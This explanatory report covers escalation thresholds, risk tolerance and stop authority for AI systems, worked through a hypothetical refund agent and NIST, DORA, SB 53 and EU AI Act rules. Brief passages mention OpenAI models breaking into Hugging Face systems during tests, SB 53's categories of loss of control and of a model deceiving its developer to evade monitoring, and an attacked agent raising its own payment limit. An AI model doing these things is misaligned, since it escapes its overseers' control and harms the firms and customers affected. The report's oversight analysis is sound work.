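# Escalation thresholds for AI systems and the authority to stop them

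## The steps between a warning and a shutdown

An escalation threshold is a level of risk or harm, fixed in advance, at which a problem with an artificial intelligence (AI) system must go to someone with more authority. Escalation can end with someone who has the power to halt the system. A company that uses AI needs thresholds for faults in its daily work, such as a chatbot that quotes customers the wrong price. Developers of the most capable models also set capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do and apply before it has harmed anyone. Governments have an interest in both kinds of threshold, and in some cases they can order a stop themselves.

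People must make some of the decisions behind a shutdown long before trouble starts. They decide how much risk is acceptable, grade the harm a fault could cause, and set thresholds to match. Once the system is running, alerts fire, people review them, someone with the authority to stop the system orders a halt, and someone decides when it may restart.

Most of these tasks appear in *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising. *AI RMF Core* calls for organisations to document their risk tolerances, monitor systems in production, and make clear who is responsible for deactivating a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. It also makes executives responsible for decisions about risk. But organisations can choose among these outcomes, in no required order,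 and NIST sets no numerical thresholds. An organisation could adopt most of them and still have no rule specifying which reading requires which person to act.

### A refund agent and its parts

A hypothetical retailer lets an AI agent approve refunds on its own. The agent receives 12,000 requests a day, or 500 an hour, and the average refund is $80. In normal operation, it wrongly approves 1% of requests, paying claims that the retailer's policy would reject.

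EU law does not define "agent", as the European Commission notes, and people use the word for quite different things. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), describes agents that break a goal into subtasks, plan a workflow, retrieve live data and carry out actions such as payments. Processing refunds is an ordinary job for such an agent, and *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), mentions it among the uses a business might already be exploring.

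The agent is built around a model, the trained program that takes in a customer's message and produces a response. The system includes the model, its written instructions, the connection to the order database, the permission to send money and the window in which customers type. A fault can be in the model or elsewhere in the system. If someone loads last year's returns policy into the instructions, the agent will pay out wrongly even if the model is sound. The retailer can remove the permission to send money from its own system, but the same model will keep running in other companies' products. An opinion piece in Gulf News makes a similar point about promises of an AI "kill switch", arguing that a provider's ability to shut down its own service does not give it control over copies that other people run independently.

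The developer is the organisation that builds a model or system, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use. If the retailer licenses its model from an outside firm, that firm is the model's developer and the retailer is the deployer of the refund agent. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" for roughly the first role. Under the Act's original wording, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a company that has a system developed for it and puts it into service under its own name can also be a provider, so one company may hold both roles. Lewis Silkin reads the CMA's guidance as holding a business responsible for its agent's actions just as it is for an employee's, even where a third party designed the agent, so licensing the model does not shift the blame for a bad refund decision.

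### From acceptable risk to restart

Every refund desk gets some claims wrong, whether people or software run it, so the retailer's directors have to decide how many mistakes they will accept in return for quick service. The company's risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk they are willing to take. Its risk tolerance is a measurable limit, for one system or one kind of harm, beyond which the company must act. If nobody has decided how much risk to accept, nobody can say whether a 1% error rate is a fault or an expected cost of doing business, and whoever is on duty ends up deciding how much of the company's money to lose.

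The company must then work out how a fault would affect people and the business, and assign it a severity level. Without severity levels, staff deal with a clumsy sentence in a refund email and a leak of customers' bank details in the order they arrive.

Grading has to cover harm that has not happened yet. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, which presents definitions drafted by an expert group, separates an AI incident, where the development or use of a system results in actual harm, from an AI hazard, where it is potentially harmful. If the retailer's staff discover in a test that the agent accepts altered receipts, they have found a hazard, which becomes an incident when a customer uses an altered receipt to take money. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" much more narrowly, as one that leads to death or serious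 harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a retailer used this definition as its only trigger for escalation, a very expensive week of bad refunds would probably not be reported to anyone senior.

A threshold turns the grades into instructions. It is a value or condition, set in advance, that requires a specific response when crossed. For example, once wrong refunds reach a set number, someone must tell the head of payments within the hour. Without a threshold, people argue about whether things are bad enough while the money is going out, and waiting is easier to argue for.

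*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST study, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants spoke of the need for "deviation thresholds", meaning set distances from a system's normal performance that would trigger a correction or a review. The workshop remarks are anonymous, and the study did not measure how many companies lack such thresholds, so it is better evidence of what specialists find missing than of how common the gap is.

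An alert signals that a threshold may have been crossed, before anyone has confirmed it. The retailer may set its limit on wrongly approved refunds, but on the day nobody knows which approvals were wrong. Rao and colleagues report that the correct answers needed to check a deployed system often come late, cost too much or do not exist. So the alert has to be based on something easier to measure, such as the total paid out since midnight. That total will also jump in the first week of January, when people return their presents, and cause a false alarm. In a quiet week, wrong refunds could exceed the limit without triggering an alert. A company with no alerts learns about its faults from customers or its accountants, usually well after the event.

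Human review is meant to separate real problems from false alarms. If the retailer skipped it and connected the alert directly to the off switch, the January returns would shut down refunds for everyone. If alerts went to a mailbox nobody had to read, they would be useless. Review can also take place without an alert. According to *I'm a consumer rights expert*, an article from the UK consumer organisation Which?, the CMA suggests that someone with suitable experience regularly read an AI returns agent's exchanges with customers.

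A reviewer who finds a real fault needs somewhere to send it. Escalation means passing a problem to people with more authority or expertise according to a stated rule. One workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues complained that it was unclear what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly. Without a plan, a company gets little benefit from the detection it paid for.

Many organisations appear to monitor their AI systems without giving anyone the right to stop them. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement, including tracking and data collection, which does not include the power to intervene. Stop authority is the recognised right to order a stop without first getting someone else's permission. A stop is any intervention that halts some or all of what a system does. It may be a temporary pause, a rollback to an earlier version, or a shutdown with no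 date for resuming. If no one holds stop authority, a reviewer who confirms at two on a Sunday morning that a fault has raised an agent's error rate has to phone around for a manager while the agent continues to decide 500 requests an hour.

Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, argue that a named person must hold this authority before anything goes wrong, because committees tend to stall when speed matters. They add that the vendor often has the power to take a system offline, although the bank must answer to the regulator. Both authors work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks and has an interest in the gap they describe, and their article reports no case of a committee stalling. Their reasoning still seems sound, and protocols for stopping a model were among the areas where US bankers surveyed by Wolters Kluwer felt least prepared.

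Even a person with clear authority to stop the agent will hesitate if doing so means no customer gets a refund until Tuesday. The retailer therefore needs a fallback to take over the work, such as clerks with a paper procedure or a simpler program that approves small claims and holds the rest. Duffus and May say that a kill switch without a tested fallback is itself a vulnerability. That may be too strong for a refund desk, where a day's delay is mostly an annoyance, but it is easier to accept for a bank's fraud checks.

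Stopping an agent does not necessarily stop what it has already set in motion. Gulf News gives the example of a payment instruction sent to another system before the halt. The business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to cancel. Wrong entries in customer records also remain until a person corrects them. Somebody must also decide when the system restarts. When no one is responsible for that decision, the system tends to be switched back on because a department wants it back, before anyone has fixed the original fault or dealt with the unfinished payments.

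### What AI changes

A bank or a retailer could follow the same steps for ordinary software, and many of the same practices apply to AI systems. But several features of AI systems make particular steps harder.

Ordinary programs often fail in ways that people notice, such as a page that does not load or an error code in a log. The refund agent sends a polite email and pays $80 whether it is right or wrong, and only a comparison with the receipt and the policy would reveal a mistake. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* lists greater opacity and less predictable failures among the differences between AI risks and those of traditional software. The same model can also give different results for the same input, so an engineer who reruns a bad refund request may see the agent refuse it correctly. Because a single error is therefore weak evidence of how the system behaves, a useful threshold will usually be based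 on the rate of errors over some period.

People mention speed most. Duffus and May warn that a model can repeat one fault across thousands of decisions before anyone sees the pattern. They contrast this with earlier tools, where staff could catch a developing problem before it spread, but they overstate the difference, since a badly written payroll program can also underpay an entire workforce overnight. The kind of work that runs at this speed has changed. A clerk used to take several minutes to judge whether a customer's story about a broken kettle was believable, and a supervisor could watch the clerk do it. Rao and colleagues found concern in the research literature that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with a live system, which matters a good deal for any plan that relies on people to check alerts.

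The refund agent also runs as many copies at once, all with the same model and instructions. Human clerks have different blind spots, so a dishonest customer who fools one may fail with the next. With the agent, wording that works in one conversation will probably work in most of the others, and customers can pass it on. Stopping only the copy that made the mistake therefore achieves almost nothing. The person with stop authority has to be able to reach every copy and any outside systems the copies have touched. These can include systems they were never meant to enter, as when OpenAI's models broke into those of the AI company Hugging Face during tests in July 2026.

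Finally, the agent's behaviour can change even if the retailer changes nothing. When the developer releases a new version of the model, the agent can become more generous or more suspicious overnight. NIST warns that changes during training, even unintentional ones, may fundamentally alter a system's performance, and participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. The retailer's staff measured the 1% figure on one version of the model, so they have to measure it again after an update. Until they do, a threshold based on the old figure may be too tight or too loose. Duffus and May recommend that deployers' contracts include a right to know when the vendor changes the model. The retailer should ask about old versions in the same negotiation, because it cannot roll back to a model that the developer no longer offers.

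## How much risk is acceptable, and who decides

When the retailer's directors decide how many refund errors to accept, they will probably start with a statement such as "we accept modest losses from refund errors in return for quick service". This sounds sensible but gives the person on duty nothing to check.

### From a sentence to a number

The directors' sentence states the company's risk appetite. NIST's glossary entry *Risk Appetite* takes its definition from COSO, a US body that writes guidance on company-wide risk management. The entry describes an appetite as set "on a broad level". The statement has to be broad because the directors also use it for risks from warehouses, lawsuits and exchange rates.

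A risk tolerance is narrower and is stated as a number. Suppose the directors decide that wrongly paid refunds may cost at most $20,000 a day. At an average of $80 each, that is 250 refunds, or about 2.1% of 12,000 requests. In normal operation the agent pays 120 bad claims a day, which costs $9,600, so the tolerance allows roughly twice the usual loss. It also allows losses of up to $7.3 million a year, and the directors should see that figure before they agree to the daily limit.

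An operator can have a colleague re-examine 240 randomly chosen decisions each day. The colleague should find two or three wrong payments in normal operation and about five at the limit. One day's sample is weak evidence, because an agent operating normally can easily make five wrong payments by chance, but several days of samples will show whether it is over the limit.

The dollar figure and the error rate match only on an average day. If requests double to 24,000 after Christmas, the normal 1% error rate produces 240 bad refunds and a loss of $19,200, which nearly uses up the tolerance even though nothing is wrong with the agent. The directors have to choose between limiting the money lost, which protects the company's cash, and limiting the error rate, which is better at revealing a fault.

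TechTarget's *Risk appetite vs. risk tolerance* explains the two terms with a speed limit. A limit of 70 mph expresses the government's appetite, and a police officer who stops only drivers doing 80 or more is applying a tolerance of 10 mph. The danger is that drivers soon learn the real limit is 80. Similarly, if the retailer aims for 1% and acts only at 2.1%, its staff may come to regard 2% as normal.

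Organisations use "risk appetite" and "risk tolerance" loosely. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, which is close to what COSO calls risk appetite. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) notes that some scholars treat the two terms as mostly synonymous. Someone reading a company's policy should therefore look for a number and a required action, whichever term the policy uses.

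The number also has to make sense to senior leaders. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, recommends that units record their technology risks in registers, which feed a risk profile for the whole enterprise. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), the aim is to express these risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them with other risks. For example, a director who doesn't know whether 2.1% is high can still compare $20,000 a day with what the company loses to shoplifting.

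### How long a service can be down

Switching the agent off also does damage, and UK financial regulators call the limit on such damage an impact tolerance. It is the maximum tolerable disruption to an important business service, measured as a length of time together with any other relevant metric. Since March 2022, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, has required firms to set an impact tolerance for each of these services.

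A firm starts with a service that outsiders depend on, such as making payments, and asks how long a disruption could last before it threatened the firm's own soundness or, for the most important firms, the stability of the financial system. The board approves this limit. Staff then map the people, systems and suppliers behind the service and test whether the firm could stay within the limit in a severe but plausible scenario. Firms have had to be able to stay within their limits since March 2025.

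A bank sets an impact tolerance, unlike a risk appetite, by assuming that the failure has already happened, so it cannot meet the tolerance by arguing that an outage is unlikely. If the bank uses AI to screen payments and has set a limit of one day, whoever halts the model at nine in the morning knows that payments must resume by nine the next day. The retailer could likewise set an impact tolerance of two days for refunds. If a faulty agent exceeded the retailer's risk tolerance, staff would have to act, and if refunds stopped as a result, they would have two days to restart them by some other means.

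The regulator defines the harm that the limit has to prevent, the firm works out the limit in hours, and the regulator can challenge the result. This is a compromise between a limit set by the state and one set by the company.

### NIST on tolerance and on ceasing deployment

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is still the current version. In July 2025, the White House told NIST that its revision should remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these topics relates to risk tolerance, but NIST may change other parts too.

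NIST does not set a risk tolerance, because the acceptable level of risk depends on the application, the law and industry norms, and will change as they do. It says organisations should follow any criteria that a regulator or professional body has already set, and define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves where there are none. It acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not worked out how to specify a tolerance. It also warns that trying to eliminate all negative risk can be counterproductive, because it takes resources away from the risks that matter most. NIST's *Manage*, part of a companion playbook, says it is standard practice to formally weigh a system's negative risks against its benefits.

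NIST is firmer about extreme cases. It says that if a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. Its examples of unacceptable risk are significant harm that is imminent, severe harm that is already occurring, and the presence of catastrophic risks.

An organisation that sets its own risk tolerance will usually also decide when a risk has become unacceptable. NIST's examples restrict that freedom only slightly. An outsider can point to severe harm that is already occurring, but a company and its critics could argue for years over whether a catastrophic risk is "present". *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) repeats NIST's clause in guidance that is also voluntary and is written mainly for developers of the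 largest models. It treats setting risk-tolerance thresholds as a minimum expectation and says developers should check those thresholds at every major decision to proceed.

### Industries where the state sets the limit

Companies in older dangerous industries have less freedom than AI developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear energy, aviation, medicines and food. They found that public agencies in those industries commonly define the acceptable level of risk, and companies have to prove that they stay within it. The agencies inspect the companies and in many cases can withdraw their licences.

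The limits take different forms. For US nuclear plants, Behrens and Özcan give a threshold of one in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the reactor core and one in a million for a large release of radiation. With 100 reactors, the first figure would mean one damaged core per century on average. The US regulator describes its figures as safety goals rather than legal limits. The UK relies less on numbers and requires nuclear operators to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be disproportionate to the benefit, the principle known as "as low as reasonably practicable". In US aviation, the probability of a critical system failure must stay below one in a billion per flight hour.

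Food agencies set maximum levels for pesticide residues, which an inspector can measure in a laboratory. Medicines regulators mostly judge case by case whether the benefit to patients outweighs the risk, and in Denmark they can revise that judgement after a drug goes on sale, as doctors report side effects. A patient who takes a risky drug also hopes to benefit from it. Someone who lives next to a reactor faces more of the danger than people 200 miles away but gets the same electricity.

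Behrens and Özcan's late-2024 comparison found that AI companies defined both the acceptable level of risk and how to measure it. Governments tested systems only when developers volunteered access. The companies' limits differed. If a model could help a science student create a pathogen, Anthropic's policy committed it to halting development, while OpenAI's did not. Some laws now attach numbers to incidents. But under voluntary practices that US agencies published in October 2026, leadership still decides when it is satisfied enough to start or resume work, according to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

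One weakness of the comparison is that Behrens and Özcan chose four industries with well-developed systems of risk assessment, so they could not have found a dangerous industry that governs itself well. Many of the rules they describe also came only after disasters. The United States introduced safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed, and the thalidomide scandal did much to shape modern medicines regulation. Still, once those industries had rules, companies no longer had the final say on how much danger the public should accept.

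### Two attempts to ask the experts

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together specialists from government, industry, academia and civil society to discuss risk tiers for advanced AI. A risk tier is a band of expected harm with responses fixed in advance. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) summarises the discussion. It reports no votes, so it shows which ideas the group took seriously but gives little evidence of how many specialists hold them.

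One proposal is to sort AI systems into risk tiers running from "acceptable" to "unacceptable". For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable but a 5% chance might not. A developer would assign a system to a tier before training, based on a forecast of its abilities, and reassess it during training, before release and whenever the system or the threats around it changed. Extra safeguards could move a system down a tier. If no safeguard reduced the risk enough, the developer should not deploy the system. Because measurements are uncertain, each boundary would have a safety margin, with wider margins in the more dangerous tiers.

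Caputo and colleagues accept that companies have the technical expertise to run much of this process, but argue that governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk society takes on. The public bears the combined risk from all developers, and no single company's limit controls that total. If ten developers each kept to a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10% a year.

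In September and October 2024, Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts, most of them from the OECD's network of AI specialists, on 98 statements about thresholds. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part, and they scored each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Who should set thresholds | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
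| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The statement that companies alone should set thresholds received the lowest score in the survey. Respondents agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold (1.44). They valued input from academic institutions (1.43) more than input from the people most affected (1.04) or the general public (0.66), which may reflect the fact that the survey was of experts.

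Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so the averages mostly reflect the views of people outside companies. The survey also did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have implied that they are. The results are good evidence that these specialists distrust limits that companies set alone, but weaker evidence for panels, because it is easy to approve of a panel without saying who would sit on it or what would happen when its members disagreed.

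### Can a company set the limit alone?

Expert opinion does not settle the matter. The argument against leaving the decision to the company runs as follows:

1. Whoever sets a risk limit is trading benefits against possible harm.
2. With some AI systems, the company collects much of the benefit, while people who never agreed to the risk would suffer much of the harm.
3. A company that suffers only part of the harm will tend to accept more risk than it would if it suffered all of it, even if its managers are honest.
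4. People exposed to serious harm are entitled to some say in how much of it they face.

Therefore, the company should not set the limit alone.

When the refund agent pays a bad claim, the retailer loses the money, so its directors can reasonably choose a limit of $20,000 a day without asking anyone else. But when the agent refuses a valid claim, a customer loses $80, and the $20,000 limit does not count that loss. If engineers make the agent stricter to stay under 250 wrong payments, it will also refuse more valid claims, and the company's figures will improve partly at honest customers' expense. The retailer needs a separate limit on wrongful refusals, and it cannot set that one as if only its own money were involved.

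Making a company liable for all the harm it causes gives it a strong reason to choose a sensible limit, but only if it can afford to pay. Liability therefore works fairly well for refunds, where the loss is small and easy to trace, but badly when the harm could exceed the company's assets. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets plans to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $100 million because it can't lose more than it owns. If it expects a profit of $500 million, releasing the model makes sense for its shareholders, but it makes sense for society only if outsiders gain at least another $500 million. Compensation also comes too late for people who have died, and it doesn't give anyone a say beforehand.

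Companies can also reply that they understand their systems better than any official does. That is usually true, and it makes them well placed to estimate the probability of a failure, but it gives them no special right to decide what probability is acceptable. In nuclear regulation, operators produce the safety analysis and the regulator decides what is acceptable. This division is harder with AI, because an official who knows too little may set a limit that nobody can measure. Some respondents to the survey had a similar worry that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

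The reply I would expect developers to press hardest is speed, since they release new models far faster than legislatures pass laws.

A detailed rule written for last year's models could easily be useless for this year's. But an outside body can set the outer limit without approving each release. Australia's aviation regulator lets operators make individual safety cases, which helps it accommodate new technology such as drones, and the Bank of England leaves banks to work out how many hours of disruption are tolerable. An outside limit also does not slow anyone down in an emergency, because the operator already knows the limit.

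Despite these replies, the argument still shows that outsiders should help set limits on harm that they would bear, but not that a government should set every limit. Under this argument, the retailer can still decide how much of its own money to risk.

### What "one in a million" can mean

Suppose a government required developers to keep the chance of a catastrophe below one in a million per year. That probability would be harder to interpret than the refund agent's 1% error rate, which describes a record of past decisions. Nobody has a comparable record for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

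Even a long period without failures is weak evidence that the risk of failure is very low. If the true yearly chance of failure is p, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million failure-free years, because (1 − p)^n takes that long to fall to 5% when p is one in a million. Running 1,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 3,000 years only if the copies failed independently, but copies of one model share the same faults.

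Aircraft engineers cannot wait for billions of flight hours to measure a rare risk, but they can estimate it from parts they can test. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, and the aircraft is in danger only when all three fail in the same hour, the chance of danger in any given hour is one in a billion. Multiplying the rates this way works only if the failures are independent. Two copies of one model are not independent, so if each misses one dangerous request in 1,000, both will probably miss the same request far more often than one time in a million.

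When there is no track record and there are no parts to test, "one in a million" can only express how strongly someone believes that the catastrophe will not happen. Such beliefs can be well informed, but they are hard to compare with a limit. If one expert says one in 1,000 and another says one in a million, the simple average is about one in 2,000, which is 500 times a limit of one in a million. Almost all of that average comes from the first expert's estimate, so a company that chooses its own experts can largely determine the result.

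Caputo and colleagues still favour numbers wherever risk modelling is possible, partly because a numerical model shows whether a safeguard makes harm less likely or less severe. They think cybersecurity is a promising case, since attacks are common, victims often report them, and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. Where the uncertainty is too large, they recommend written scenarios. The full scenario coming true would mark the highest tier, and partial signs of it would mark lower ones.

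The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed gave only weak support to numerical thresholds. Agreement with the statement that thresholds should be numbers, or at least ranges, averaged 0.62, and 32% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. On whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically rule out deployment, the average was exactly zero, mainly because respondents did not trust current methods of estimating risk. That position is reasonable when nobody can check the estimated probability, but the retailer can count its bad refunds, so it would have little reason to take the same position.

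A limit written in words, such as "no serious harm to customers", requires no statistics, but people can argue over what counts as serious while the harm continues. The UK's nuclear rule is also written in words, and it works partly because a regulator reads each operator's case and can reject it. Inside a company, the person who interprets the limit may also be responsible for the product that would have to stop.

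An operator can often avoid both problems by basing the threshold on an event that someone can observe. The retailer can't estimate the yearly chance that its agent will leak every customer's bank details, but it can require staff to tell the head of security within the hour if the agent sends even one customer's account number to the wrong person. Staff can follow that rule without knowing a probability, though someone must first decide that one leaked account number is more serious than 100 bad refunds.

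## Measuring severity: from a technical fault to its consequences

An engineer who monitors the refund agent sees technical measures, such as the share of sampled decisions that turn out to be wrong. The head of payments needs to know how much money is going out, which customers are worse off and whether the company is breaking the law. Staff should work out how to estimate these consequences from the technical measures before a fault occurs, because they will have little time to do so during one.

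### From an error rate to money and people

The agent handles 500 requests an hour and, at its normal error rate of 1%, loses $9,600 a day. If a faulty update raises the rate to 20%, the agent pays 100 bad claims an hour, at a cost of $8,000. That uses up the directors' daily tolerance of $20,000 in 2.5 hours. If nobody finds the fault for a full day, it costs $192,000 and leaves staff with 2,400 mistaken payments to trace. An agent with the same 20% error rate but only ten requests a day would lose $160, so the error rate alone is a poor measure of severity.

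Duration is measured from the first bad refund, which may come long before the first complaint. If the update goes live at 2 a.m. and a clerk notices at 9 a.m., the fault has cost $56,000 by then. Banks and insurers in the EU have to measure duration this way under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers technology failures at financial firms. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets DORA's detailed thresholds, requires firms to use their logs to find the start time if they learn that an incident began before anyone detected it.

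The same regulation requires a firm to add up its costs, including stolen funds, overtime, compensation to customers, lost revenue and legal advice, but excluding routine maintenance, later improvements and insurance premiums. The firm may not subtract money it recovers. If the retailer followed this method and persuaded customers to return half of the $192,000, the incident would keep its original grade. That seems right, since the recovery depends on the customers' honesty, not on how badly the agent failed.

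Drift is a gradual change in a system's performance or in the data it receives, and a daily limit can miss it. Suppose the agent's error rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point each day. On the tenth day it reaches 2%, and that day's errors cost $19,200, which is still within the tolerance. By then the retailer has lost $52,800 more than usual. If the rate stayed at 2%, the errors would cost an extra $3.5 million a year without breaking the daily limit. The retailer needs a second limit, on losses over a month or longer.

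Staff can't grade the severity of an unauthorised action by an error rate, because even one such action may matter. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 6 for what an agent does when someone attacks it. An attempt that a control blocks scores 1. A completed action that affects only the current user scores 2 if it is reversible and 3 if it is not. The score rises to 4 when the effects reach another person or an outside address, to 5 when the agent gains new permissions, and to 6 when it completes a chain of increasingly harmful actions. If an attacker got the refund agent to raise its own payment limit, that would score 5 even if the agent had not yet paid out any money. The scale doesn't measure the size of the harm, so permanently deleting the current user's entire account scores lower than sending one stray email to a stranger.

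The $20,000 tolerance doesn't count losses to customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. A fault that made the agent reject 100 valid claims an hour would cost those customers $8,000 an hour, as much as the faulty update cost the company.

### An amber level and a red level

The retailer can put these conversions into a table with two severity levels. Amber means someone senior must know soon, and red means the agent must stop before anyone is told.

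| Consequence | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Money wrongly paid | More than $833 an hour, averaged over four hours | More than $4,000 in one hour, or $20,000 in a day |
| Valid claims refused | More than 10 an hour, averaged over four hours | More than 50 in one hour |
| Customer data | One account number sent to the wrong person | Account numbers of two or more customers |
| Unauthorised action | A control blocks the attempt | The agent completes the action |
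| Safety | The agent closes a claim that mentions an injury without passing it to a person | The agent tells a customer that a product reported as dangerous is safe to use |
| Reputation | Ten complaints about the same fault in a day | None: bad publicity alone does not stop the agent |
| **Response** | The person on duty tells the head of payments within the hour (for a data leak, the head of security) | The person on duty pauses the agent, hands refunds to the clerks and then phones the head of payments |

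At the amber threshold of $833 an hour, the agent would lose the tolerated $20,000 in 24 hours. At the red threshold of $4,000 an hour, it would lose that much in five hours. The 20% fault passes the red threshold within half an hour. A milder fault that raised the error rate to 3% would cost $1,200 an hour and trigger only amber, which is reasonable because losses would take more than 16 hours to reach $20,000.

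A simpler rule would set amber at $15,000 lost since midnight. But with the 20% fault, the loss would pass $15,000 after nearly two hours and $20,000 less than 40 minutes later. Someone who took the full hour allowed for telling the head of payments would do so after the loss had exceeded the tolerance.

All these figures are estimates made on the day, but even a small sample is enough to distinguish a severe fault from normal operation. A colleague who checks 50 recent decisions should find about ten wrong at a 20% error rate, but usually none or one at 1%.

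The table has no row for breaking the law because the person on duty overnight can't judge whether the company has done so. The most likely breaches are refusing refunds that customers are legally owed and leaking customers' bank details, and staff can count cases of both.

When several rows apply, the worst one should set the level. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) grades chatbots' answers to patients this way, on a scale from 0 to 5. "Stop your insulin" scores 5, and a suggestion to try a saline rinse scores 1. An answer's overall score is its highest in any category, and the paper separately counts the categories involved. Averaging would obscure a lethal score in one category if the answer were harmless in several others. The retailer should keep a similar count, since three ambers in one afternoon probably have a common cause.

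### Why multiplying likelihood by impact can misrank risks

Severity grades also help a company decide which risks to work on before anything goes wrong. Many organisations use a risk matrix. Staff score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiply the two scores, and deal with the risks with the highest results first. This is quick, but it can put risks in the wrong order.

Suppose the retailer scores likelihood as 2 for a yearly chance of 1–10% and 4 for a chance of 50–90%. It scores impact as 3 for a loss of $10,000–$100,000 and 5 for a loss above $1 million. A wave of fraudulent claims has a 60% chance of costing $20,000, so it scores 4 × 3 = 12. A leak of every customer's bank details has an 8% chance of costing $20 million, so it scores 2 × 5 = 10. The retailer would deal with the fraud first, even though the expected cost (probability multiplied by loss) is $12,000 for the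 fraud and $1.6 million for the leak.

The error comes from treating ranks as quantities. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) makes this point about the severity labels in the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rank harms but do not show that the levels are evenly spaced. If the retailer renumbered its impact levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the levels would stay in the same order, but the fraud would score 400 and the leak 20,000. The first ranking therefore depended on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

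The bands also discard information, since a 51% chance and an 89% chance receive the same score. A matrix ranks two risks reliably when one scores higher on both scales, but in those cases the ranking is clear without a matrix. Where the retailer has evidence for both the probability and the loss, it should multiply the actual figures. The 8% chance of a leak is only a guess, so for that risk the retailer should rely on its rule about the first leaked account number.

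### What the law counts as an incident

DORA, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require companies to report some incidents to the authorities, but each sets a different threshold.

Under the European Commission's detailed rules for DORA, an incident is "major" if it affects critical services and also meets a second test. A malicious break-in that may lead to data loss is enough for the second test. Otherwise, the incident must cross at least two of six thresholds:

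- It affects more than 10% of the clients who use the service, more than 100,000 clients, or more than 10% of the service's average daily transactions. Some effects on other financial firms or on especially important clients also count.
- It harms the firm's reputation, for example through media coverage or repeated complaints from different clients.
- It lasts more than 24 hours, or puts a technology service behind a critical function out of action for more than two hours.
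- It affects at least two EU member states.
- It damages or exposes data in a way that harms the business or its ability to meet regulatory requirements.
- It has cost more than €100,000, or probably will.

Thresholds for reporting to a regulator are too slow to serve as a company's own alarm. The retailer is not a financial firm, but suppose a bank had an agent with the same numbers supporting a critical service. With the 20% fault, the bank could soon forecast a loss above €100,000. If only the mistaken payments count as affected, they would pass 10% of daily transactions 12 hours after the fault began. Unless it had crossed another threshold sooner, the bank would have a major incident only then, after losing $96,000.

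SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
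2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. For the first and third kinds of incident, however, one injury is enough. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

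Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" must involve a death or other serious harm, or a breach of any size of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

| | DORA | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Financial firms | Developers of the largest models | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models |
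| Least harm that counts | Two thresholds crossed, or a break-in that may lead to data loss | One injury, after a theft of weights or a loss of control | Serious harm, or a rights breach of any size |
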